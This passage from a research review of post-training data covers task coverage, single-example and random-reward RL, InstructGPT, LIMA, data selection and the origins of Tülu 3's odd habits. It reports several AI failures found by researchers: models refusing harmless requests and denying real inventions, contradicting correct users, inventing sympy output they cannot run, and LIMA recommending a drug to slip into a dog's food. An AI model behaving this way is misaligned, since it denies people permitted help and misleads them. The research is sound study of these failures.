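Results for the two starting models also suggest that supervised fine-tuning protected performance on the tasks it covered and made performance on omitted tasks more fragile. When Liu and colleagues trained both models on Sokoban, success at WebShop fell by 56% for the first but only 11% for the second, which had seen WebShop during fine-tuning. That fine-tuning did not include Sokoban, and training on WebShop raised the first model's success at Sokoban by 2% but reduced the second's by 36%, or about five percentage points. The fine-tuning examples for WebShop and ALFWorld were the model's own attempts, including failed ones, so coverage helped even without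 good example answers.

Brittleness can come from training without reasoning as well as from the choice of tasks. Liu and colleagues repeated the training without letting the agents reason step by step before acting. The first starting model did slightly better on ALFWorld itself, reaching 77% instead of 73%. But when they trained the second model on ALFWorld without reasoning, its success at WebShop dropped to 1.0%, compared with 30.5% for the agent that reasoned.

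### Training on one mathematics problem

One result seems to contradict all of this. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

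The single problem was in geometry. Wang and colleagues looked more closely at an algebra problem. Training on it alone worked about as well, raising the score to 74.0%. The problem gave the pressure of wind on a sail as $P = kAV^3$, where $A$ is the sail's area and $V$ the wind's speed. The model had to work out that $k = 1/256$ and then that $V = \sqrt[3]{2048}$, which is about 12.7. The answer key gave 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The model attempted this problem 1,024 times at every training step. Soon it was solving the problem nearly every time, but its scores on other problems continued to improve for more than a thousand steps. Eventually its reasoning on the sail problem became multilingual gibberish, while its answers to other problems remained clear.

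The sail problem can hardly have taught the model geometry or number theory, yet the model improved at both. Wang and colleagues think that it already had considerable reasoning ability and that training brought it out. Before training, it usually solved every part of the sail problem except the final cube root. On some test problems it repeated a meaningless word and never gave an answer. Much of the improvement came from correcting faults like this, although Wang and colleagues found that the sail problem improved the model further. They also trained it without any reward for correct answers, keeping only a term that encourages varied outputs. The score still rose to 63.4%, an improvement about 70% as large as in their best run.

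Other researchers went further and gave rewards at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, random rewards raised the MATH500 score of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2, two other families of open models, gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributed it to contamination, meaning that the test problems had been in Qwen's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen correctly completed 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model completed 3.8%.

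Contamination is probably not the whole explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a marginal improvement on LiveMathBench, a test without the same signs of memorization. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests it had only learned to present its answers properly. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the original random-reward experiment left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to such details. It argues that training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and training settings.

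The instructions around a problem can affect training more than the problem itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the problems with random text and trained an OLMo-2 model on random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the random text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

This makes it hard to judge a training set by its effect on benchmark scores. A developer who trained only Qwen might conclude that a dataset teaches mathematics when any dataset, or even random rewards, would have raised the score. A fair comparison needs several starting models and test questions written after their pretraining. Wang and colleagues also tried other models, including Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The sail problem raised its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, and the set of 1,209 problems raised it to 43.2%. The single problem again did as well as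 the large set, but both gains were much smaller than Qwen's.

The experiment suggests that a developer may need very few RL tasks to bring out an ability the model already has. It does not show that coverage is unnecessary, because pretraining had already covered mathematics in depth. When so few tasks are needed, carefully chosen ones may do better than a random sample. Wang and colleagues ranked problems by how much the model's success rate on each had varied during an earlier training run. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 16 highest-ranked problems gave an average of 42.5% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.2% for 16 random problems. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), researchers went further and wrote a single problem for breadth, combining several sciences and many skills. It worked better than any naturally occurring single problem they tried.

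### Thousands of synthetic companies

Many developers have instead generated large numbers of environments. Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *AGENTMERCURY*, used language models to invent companies, each with its own records and software, across 14 industries and 50 countries. In a typical task, an agent looks things up in email, chat and customer records, then changes an entry. A program checks the resulting database. The training collection had 43,300 tasks, ten for each of about 4,300 companies.

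One training run used only 3,200 of these tasks, or 7.4%, drawn from a shuffled list, but they came from 53.5% of the companies and included 75.8% of the tools. Random sampling alone explains the first figure, because a 7.4% sample has about a $0.926^{10}$, or 46%, chance of missing all ten of a company's tasks, so we would expect it to reach 54% of companies. A modest random sample can thus cover a large collection well, provided that no important kind of task is rare.

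The training helped Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, on tests that Jeong and Yoon had not used to design the environments. Its average score on a benchmark of business tasks rose from 12.3 to 15.7, although it got worse in one of the eight business areas. It also improved from 48.8 to 58.7 on airline customer service and from 45.9 to 56.0 on the 2026 AIME. Liu and colleagues had seen held-out scores fall, so these gains are an encouraging sign for varied training, but the two experiments also used different models, tests and training methods.

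Jeong and Yoon compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so they can't separate the benefit of varied environments from the benefit of RL on almost any task. The random-reward experiments make it hard to interpret results such as the improvement in mathematics after practice with customer records. The model also became much less likely during training to run out of space before finishing a response, which could raise its mathematics score without making it better at mathematics.

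Jeong and Yoon's own analysis shows that the collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Many task descriptions follow the same templates, and 8.3% of tasks have a near-duplicate, usually at a different company. More than half the tasks are mainly about customer records. Every company starts with the same ten tools, and each additional type of record adds four more, for searching, listing, reading and updating, so companies have only 10, 14, 18, 22 or 26 tools. Jeong and Yoon drew their training tasks at random, but from a population they had invented. Its proportions depend on how the generator works, and nobody has shown that they match those of real offices.

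### More tasks or more attempts

Testing whether variety matters more than quantity requires varying one while holding the other constant. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had to use tools for calculations. The model wrote its own training tasks, each with a program to check the answer, an example solution and three examples of failure. An automatic filter discarded any task whose checking program rejected the solution or accepted a failure, and only 5.2% passed.

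Zhou and colleagues then trained on 200, 400 or 800 tasks and varied the number of attempts at each. More attempts always improved performance on the training tasks. On separate test tasks, more attempts made the model slightly worse when it had trained on 200 tasks, helped only a little with 400, and steadily improved performance with 800. For the same amount of training, adding distinct tasks worked better than adding attempts at each task.

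One problem was enough for Wang and colleagues, but 200 tasks were too few for Zhou and colleagues. The difference is probably that the mathematics model already knew how to solve most of what it was later tested on, while the Llama model still had to learn how its tools worked. If so, variety matters most where pretraining has left gaps. This is an inference from two experiments that differ in many other ways. Zhou and colleagues also made their comparison in only one environment. They varied the number of tasks rather than the number of kinds of task, and found that agents mostly gained skills specific to that environment.

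A developer can also add many tasks and still leave part of the situation constant. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), Kim, Choi and colleagues studied the harness, the software around a model that presents its tools and reports what happens after each action. They trained agents on chores in ALFWorld with 13 tools that had simple names such as "Go". At test time they kept the chores the same but renamed the tools. In some tests they also merged the tools into five larger ones, so that the agent had to call a single tool and specify whether to move, open or close something.

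Agents trained with a minimal harness did well until the tools were merged, then failed far more often. Agents trained with a more informative harness adapted much better. The fullest version of the informative harness explained each tool in detail and listed the tools usable at each step. With the minimal harness, each tool name stood for the same function in every training task, so an agent could succeed by memorizing commands without reading the descriptions. The list gave the other agents a reason to check which tools they had, although it also gave them information they might not have in a real workplace. Adding the informative harness only after training worked less well than training with it from the start.

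## Instruction tuning: users' real prompts against small curated sets

The experiments on RL agents used tasks that researchers had written or generated. A developer with customers can also train on what people have already asked for. OpenAI did this early on with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared InstructGPT with models tuned on public collections of language tasks. The comparison is a rough natural experiment on whether real prompts make better training data.

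### Prompts from OpenAI's customers

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers using the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. People seldom gave instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors had to write the prompts for the first version of InstructGPT. Once customers could use that version, OpenAI collected the instructions they gave it.

Almost half of these prompts (45.6%) asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6% and summaries 4.2%. Only 3.5% asked the model to classify something, 2.6% to answer a question about a supplied text and 1.9% to extract information. The remaining 3.5% fitted none of these categories.

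This was not a random sample of use. OpenAI left out the prompts that customers' own products sent, because it was easier to get consent in the Playground. It took at most 200 prompts from any one user, dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another, and filtered out personal information. Contractors skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear. The cap and the removal of duplicates made the sample more varied, but it reflected less accurately how often customers made each kind of request. If one customer had sent the same template 10,000 times with different product names, OpenAI's sample would hardly contain it, even though it would make up much of a random sample of requests. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the customers did not represent all users of language models. For most of the project they came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, and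 about 96% of the data was in English.

OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on example answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the first model with RL, using the second model's predictions as the reward.

For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which researchers had built by adding instructions to existing datasets. On prompts from customers who did not appear in the training data, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer 78% of the time over the FLAN model's, 79% over the T0 model's, and 85% over plain GPT-3's.

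Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons for InstructGPT's advantage over FLAN and T0. First, public datasets tend to contain tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and question answering, but these two made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard to build public datasets with inputs as varied as those of real users.

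### What else differed

InstructGPT was also trained with RL based on human rankings, which the FLAN and T0 models lacked, so OpenAI's intermediate model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, is a fairer comparison. Contractors preferred the FLAN model's answers to this model's 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8%. So even without RL, training on about 13,000 of OpenAI's examples worked better for customers' prompts than training on a million public ones.

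But contractors wrote 89% of the training prompts at this stage (11,295 of 12,725). Customers wrote 80% of the prompts used later for ranking and all of those used for RL. Perhaps 1,430 customer prompts were enough, or perhaps the contractors were good at imagining what customers would ask. OpenAI had told them to vary the tasks and to base some prompts on the uses that people described when applying for access.

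The answers differed too. Contractors wrote OpenAI's examples to its guidelines, whereas the answer in a public dataset is often a label or a short phrase. Mostly the same team of contractors also judged the results. The comparison shows that FLAN and T0 were a poor substitute for what customers wanted, but it can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effects of the answers and the training method.

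RL on customers' prompts also made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's pretraining text into the RL stage reduced these declines but did not eliminate them all.

Results on rare kinds of prompt were mixed. InstructGPT could often answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, though its training included very little of either. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the false premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that few training prompts contained false premises, and thought that deliberately collecting difficult examples would help. Doing so would oversample such questions, because customers seldom asked them.

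### A thousand hand-picked examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took nearly the opposite approach. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without RL or records of use. They took 400 questions with their answers from the Stack Exchange sites, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces from a Reddit writing forum and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves.

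They wanted varied prompts and answers in a uniform style. On Stack Exchange, they sampled subjects more evenly than in proportion to site size, and kept only highly rated answers of a suitable length. They gave up natural proportions to get coverage and better answers.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. Like the training prompts, the test prompts were not a sample of real use. Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of them and took 70 from Reddit. Separate groups of researchers wrote the training and test prompts, but they had been in contact and shared some ideas about what to ask.

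LIMA also tested the effects of training data diversity, quality and quantity on a smaller model, with ChatGPT grading the answers from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions led to higher grades than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts were all "how to" questions, though the two sources differ in other ways as well. Removing the quality filters lowered the grade by half a point. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no difference.

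LIMA did poorly in situations its training examples didn't cover. None of the 1,000 examples had more than one exchange, and in ten test conversations LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. When the researchers trained a new version with 30 conversations added, it failed on one of 46. LIMA also had trouble with requests for a particular structure, such as a plan with named sections, until the researchers added six examples of such requests. The 30 conversations made up less than 3% of the new training set, probably far below the share of such conversations in real use. The tests were small, but the improvement is good evidence that covering a kind of situation can matter much more than matching how often it occurs.

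A few examples of a task were not always enough, though. LIMA's training set had 13 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When asked what to slip into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, it recommended a drug.

### How much fine-tuning can teach

Zhou and colleagues explained these results with their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set is enough as long as it shows the right style across varied prompts. The mathematics model that improved after training on a single problem seems to fit this hypothesis.

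Crowd workers' preferences are weak evidence of how capable a model is, because people can mistake style for ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models fine-tuned to imitate commercial ones. The open models copied the commercial models' style but remained well behind in factual accuracy, programming and problem solving, and crowd workers had trouble noticing this gap.

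Later researchers measured skills directly. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that on tasks such as mathematics, improvements in style and format leveled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning kept improving with more examples, and models could also learn facts missing from their pretraining data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly found that superficial changes were enough to make a model safer and less toxic, but left a gap in mathematics and truthfulness.

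The dispute has continued partly because the original statement did not precisely define terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defends a strong version, that post-training cannot bring out any ability the model didn't acquire in pretraining. Its evidence is that a model needed only 1,000 examples to match the reasoning of o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model. That result shows how much pretraining can supply, but it doesn't rule out later training adding more. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), by contrast, found in experiments on a small model that minimal fine-tuning taught the form of an answer and RL then improved the reasoning. A small curated set therefore looks sufficient for style, while skills that pretraining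 left incomplete need more data.

### Selecting examples from pools of millions

Choosing and writing examples by hand is slow, and developers now often fine-tune on hundreds of thousands of examples. Many researchers have tried to automate selection by scoring the examples in a large existing collection, or pool, and keeping the best. They compare their methods with random selection from the same pool, which is surprisingly hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested several methods for choosing 10,000 examples from large pools, and none consistently beat random selection by more than one percentage point.

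Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, made much larger selections. They built their pools from the data sources behind Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, two families of open models. Their best method, RDS+, looks for examples that resemble those in a target task:

1. Collect some queries, which are example questions and answers from the target task. Ivison and colleagues used between eight and 500 per task.
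2. Run every query and every example in the pool through a language model. For each token (a word or part of one), the model produces a vector, which is a long list of numbers.
3. Average the vectors within each text, giving token $i$ of $L$ the weight $w_i = i/(1+2+\dots+L)$. Later tokens count for more because the model has processed more of the text by then.
4. Calculate how similar each query's average is to that of each example in the pool.
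5. Let the queries take turns. Each adds the most similar example still available, until the set is large enough. To prepare one model for several tasks, the tasks take turns in the same way.

When Ivison and colleagues averaged the similarity scores across tasks instead of selecting examples for each task in turn, the average result fell from 50.9 to 47.9. Mathematics examples tended to have higher similarity scores, so they probably crowded out examples for other tasks.

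The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks. The first two columns use a separate selection and model for each benchmark, while the last uses a single model for all seven.

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Text similarity, GTR model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Text similarity, NV model | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
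| LESS | 44.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Random, equal numbers per source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Random, whole pool | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Medium perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |

LESS estimates whether training on an example would help the model with the queries. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and IFD measures how much a question helps the model predict its answer. These last two score an example without reference to any target, and they did worse than random selection at every size. The methods that use queries mostly did better, but they had information about the tests that random selection lacked. RDS+ beat the mixture that Tülu 2's developers assembled by hand, which averaged 49.5.

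Selection also takes computing power. By Ivison and colleagues' formulas, scoring 5.8 million examples takes about 190 times as much computation as training on 10,000 of them. It would be better to use that computation to train on a larger random sample. RDS+ became worth the computation at around 326,000 examples, and training on that selection did as well as training on the whole pool.

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested whether similarity to the queries predicts usefulness. They sorted a pool into ten groups by distance from the queries and trained a model on 500 examples from each. When they measured distance with LESS, the more distant groups gave higher loss on the queries. The relationship was weak with the vectors from RDS+, and in one case the most distant group gave the lowest loss. Targeted selection usually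 helped when they chose only a few hundred examples, but random selection often matched or beat popular methods as the number approached 10,000. The ranking of methods also changed with another pool. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) describes a newer method that learns how to score examples. It beat RDS+ by 1.95% and LESS by 2.55% on average across mathematics and programming.

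### What a random draw represents

Random selection from a pool is representative sampling in Brunswik's sense only if the pool is the population of interest. About 71% of Ivison and colleagues' 5.8 million examples came from Open Orca, a dataset made by having GPT models answer FLAN questions, and another 23% came from FLAN itself. So about 94% of a random draw would derive from FLAN, the collection that had served OpenAI's customers poorly. The pool also contained LIMA's examples, but a random draw of 10,000 would include only about two of them.

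The makeup of a pool can affect the results. More than half of the Tülu 3 pool came from one mathematics dataset. Random selection from the whole pool scored 81.2 on grade-school mathematics, compared with 77.6 for RDS+. But it scored 76.4 on programming, where taking equal numbers from each source scored 87.2. The proportions in the pool depend on how many examples someone happened to produce, not on how often people ask for mathematics or code.

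Random selection should work well when the pool matches the target. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) includes a case where the training and target examples come from the same dataset, and there its selection method did only slightly better than random selection.

Ivison and colleagues also tried to select for real use by taking their queries from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting model averaged 47.8, compared with 47.5 for random selection with equal numbers per source. Queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests, gave an average of 50.4. On the Tülu 3 pool, however, they gave 67.3, compared with 74.7 for random selection. None of the seven benchmarks is a sample of real use, so these scores don't show whether the WildChat selection would have served WildChat's users better.

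Other researchers choose examples that cover all the kinds in a pool, instead of those most similar to a target. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) applied this approach to 50,000 Tülu 3 examples. On two broad benchmarks, it was the only method tested that consistently matched or beat training on all 50,000, even when it used as few as 5% of them. *H-MSAE* (2026) combined coverage with a measure of quality to choose 50,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 examples. Models of three sizes did better when trained on these than on a random 50,000 or the full set. These results suggest that covering a pool works better than reproducing its proportions, but selection can't add a kind of request that the pool lacks.

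### Training on logs of real conversations

Public logs come closer to real use, but each represents a particular population of users and requests. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record their conversations, and collected a million. People who accept such an offer may differ from paying customers, and those with confidential work have good reason to decline. *WildVis* (2024) found a distinct cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat, and one about chemistry in another public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

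A few sources can also dominate a log. When preparing a larger version of WildChat, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 internet addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, or about 218 each. It kept 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. The later records still had huge spikes in activity, much of it not really conversation, so for some purposes the paper used only conversations from before September 2024. Safety filtering also changes the sample. The standard release of WildChat omits conversations that automatic filters marked as toxic (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 2026). A developer who trains on that release loses many of the situations in which a model needs to respond carefully.

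In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on WildChat conversations, using a method that learns from users' replies. They compared two sets of about 14,000 conversations, one drawn at random and the other selected from the roughly 3% in which users gave some feedback, such as asking for a correction. Training on the selected set improved all five benchmark scores. Training on the random set improved three scores by smaller amounts and lowered the score on hard mathematics and programming requests from 14.0 to 13.4. The selection suited the method, which can learn little from a conversation without feedback.

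When Kleine Buening and colleagues instead trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The prompts were real, but the answers came from older models, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. This is direct evidence that realistic situations don't make up for poor example answers.

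*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) avoided this problem by keeping WildChat users' messages and discarding ChatGPT's answers. It also removed the Midjourney requests and kept only users with enough history and useful feedback. The paper reports finding no public log of people working through complex reasoning problems, so the reasoning part of the training used simulated users who asked mathematics questions and pointed out the model's mistakes.

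## Tülu 3: odd habits traced to separately curated datasets

Real conversations from WildChat made up about a tenth of the fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The rest came from 18 other datasets, most of them aimed at a particular skill. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (*Tulu 3*, 2024) took one skill at a time, such as mathematics, and looked for the data that gave the best score on it, ignoring all other scores. They then combined these mixtures and added or dropped datasets to improve the skills that lagged. Mathematics ended up as 36% of the 939,344 examples and programming as 15%. These shares came from tuning the mixture on test scores, not from how often people ask for either. Removing the WildChat conversations, however, lowered the smaller model's score on AlpacaEval from 12.4 to 7.5.

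Each dataset also had its own vocabulary, layout and style of answer. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models pick up unintended habits from data assembled this way. Developers write or collect each chunk of data to teach one behavior, but the prompts in a chunk tend to share incidental features, and the model may learn to produce the behavior whenever those features appear. Researchers call this kind of mistake shortcut learning, and they usually know which feature the model should have relied on. That is less clear in post-training, because the examples demonstrate a behavior, such as refusing, but rarely show when the model should not produce it.

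### Searching for misplaced behavior

Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF to find such habits without knowing in advance what they are. It needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

1. A language model describes the features, or attributes, of the prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, such as being in Russian or asking for a yes or no.
2. The researcher writes a rubric for one kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right.
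3. SURF draws up to five attributes at random for each of about 360 new prompts, and a language model writes prompts to fit.
4. The model under test answers them. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rubric, with anything above 70 counting as a clear failure.
5. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts so far and favors their attributes in the next round. An attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that used it.

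An attribute shared by three kept prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70 therefore has a weight of 240, and SURF draws it three times as often as one found only in a prompt that scored 80. Murray and colleagues usually ran about 15 searches in parallel, because each tended to settle on different attributes.

The table shows what percentage of the 75 prompts from each search produced a failure.

| Model | Unneeded code | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Contradicting a correct user | Refusing a harmless request |
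|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 91 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 63 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4 | 60 | 13 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 100 | 85 | 97 |

These percentages are almost useless for estimating how often users meet the failures. SURF keeps the worst prompts it can find, so a score of 100 means only that it filled its list with bad refusals. It searches for what Brunswik called "occasional major failures" without estimating how common they are. The failures weren't flukes, though. When Murray and colleagues reworded the top prompts and asked for 100 answers to each version, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent.

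Some failures depended on wording in ways that are hard to explain. Haiku 4.5 answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" in all 20 tries of each, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" When asked whether 5+8=13, it called the sum incorrect and gave 5+8=13 as the right answer, so it could do the arithmetic.

Murray and colleagues ran these searches without the system prompt, the long set of instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its own products. Adding it greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. People using Claude through Anthropic's app would probably have seen fewer failures than programmers calling the model without it.

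### From a habit back to its examples

The companies that make the commercial models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check where these habits came from. Ai2 released all of Tülu 3's training data, and Murray and colleagues wrote a tool called TURF to search it, starting from a single bad answer.

Beforehand, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training response. TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups by meaning, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" fall together. The tracing then has four steps:

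1. One language model describes the bad answer without seeing the rubric, and another picks out the descriptions most responsible for the failure. With a single judge that saw both, the descriptions tended to come out as useless remarks such as "didn't follow instructions."
2. TURF finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that are closest in meaning.
3. It looks up the prompts that went with those responses and counts how often each group of prompt descriptions appears.
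4. It compares these counts with the features of the prompt that failed. The feature with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

SURF had found that Tülu 3 sometimes responded to formal vocabulary in a prompt with unrequested code. TURF gave "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" as the trigger, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. This count is only a lead, because TURF doesn't compare it with how common the feature is in the rest of the data. A direct search supported the lead, finding that "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data and that 85% of those uses are in one programming dataset.

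A more damaging habit came from NuminaMath, a mathematics dataset in which 65% of responses use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the library's output. LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use for typesetting, appears in 23% of NuminaMath's prompts but only 0.07% of those in the other mathematics sets. Based on Lambert and colleagues' counts, about 99% of the mathematics prompts with LaTeX came from NuminaMath, compared with about 16% of those without it. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another source without changing their meaning, Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. The habit had survived a final stage of RL that rewarded only correct answers.

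Layout had a similar effect on reasoning. In some of Tülu 3's training tasks, the model has to extract facts from a text, with headings such as "Context:" and a request for a yes or no. Murray and colleagues gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout but left out any request for a short answer. Tülu 3 wrote 70% less on average, often a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, trained by another company on other data, hardly changed, so the new layout had not simply made the questions harder. Testing Tülu 3 on only one of the two layouts would give a developer a misleading idea of how well it reasons.

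Very small parts of the training data can also change a model's behavior. Ai2's developers wrote 24 prompts about who Tülu 3 is and repeated them to make 240 (Murray and colleagues count 220). These were among 940,000 examples, yet they were enough to make the model sometimes claim that Ai2 had made other companies' models. A few examples of refusing to give technical details of the iPhone 13 led it to refuse many kinds of harmless questions about that phone.

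Tülu 3 often ends its answers to mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct." Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already independently traced this habit to the training data in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, starting from the data rather than the behavior. They looked for features of prompts and responses that occur together unusually often in 10,000 training examples, then checked whether the model had learned the link. The model had learned it, and also used the phrase on some programming questions that had several parts and a named character. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data. Murray and colleagues found it in over 100,000 examples. When they deleted it from all of them and trained again, the model never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source.

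### Rejecting true inventions

Correcting a behavior that developers want in some situations is harder than deleting a stock phrase that nobody wanted the model to learn. About 11,000 of Tülu 3's examples come from CoCoNot, a dataset for teaching models when not to go along with a request. Around 250 of these ask about inventions that never happened, for example by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake. After training, Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

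Murray and colleagues trained a series of models, varying the number of these corrections and of added examples that asked about real inventions in the same form and answered normally. Models denied fewer real inventions when they had trained on fewer corrections or more of the real examples. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions, so the fix did little harm to that ability. Removing the rest of CoCoNot also made the models less inclined to contradict people in general. The error apparently came from both a general tendency to push back and a specific form of question that triggered it.

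In Brunswik's terms, the form of the question and the falsehood of its premise were tied cues. The 250 examples fit both the rule "reject claims that someone invented something they didn't" and the rule "reject any question of the form *when did X invent Y*." The pretraining data must have included many texts about Franklin, which favored the first rule, but the model still partly learned the second. The reconstruction of Brunswik's argument for training data left open whether pretraining would lead a model to the right rule in such cases, and here it did so only some of the time.

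The repair was a designed contrast that kept the wording fixed and varied whether the premise was true. This is closer to the factorial experiments Brunswik criticized than to his own method. A sample of real use might not have worked instead, because Tülu 3 already had 100,000 real conversations in its training data and the habit formed anyway. If one conversation in 10,000 asks when somebody invented something, that sample would contain about ten such questions, compared with 250 corrections.

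A training set drawn entirely from real use would probably have avoided this error, because people who ask such questions presumably tend to name the right inventor. But it would also have contained few false premises, which may be why InstructGPT offered theories when asked about eating socks after meditating. Developers write special datasets to fill such gaps, but a dataset made up only of false premises creates a new correlation between the form of a question and a false premise. Ai2's developers knew that fine-tuning directly on such data can make models refuse too much. *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman et al., 2024), which introduced CoCoNot, had warned of this, and Lambert and colleagues report that contrasting examples helped to prevent it. Those examples evidently didn't prevent the error on questions about inventions.

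The absence of earlier text may also have been part of the cue. When Murray and colleagues put other exchanges before the question, Tülu 3 denied fewer true inventions, even when the added exchanges corrected false ones. All the other searches and tracing used single prompts with no conversation before them, so they show little about what happens later in a long exchange.

### What later training does to a habit

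Murray and colleagues looked for causes only in the SFT data, although Tülu 3 went through two more stages: direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, and RL on tasks with checkable answers. Over these stages, some of the habits they measured grew stronger and others grew weaker, unpredictably, but they generally did not disappear. Larger versions of Tülu 3 had them too.

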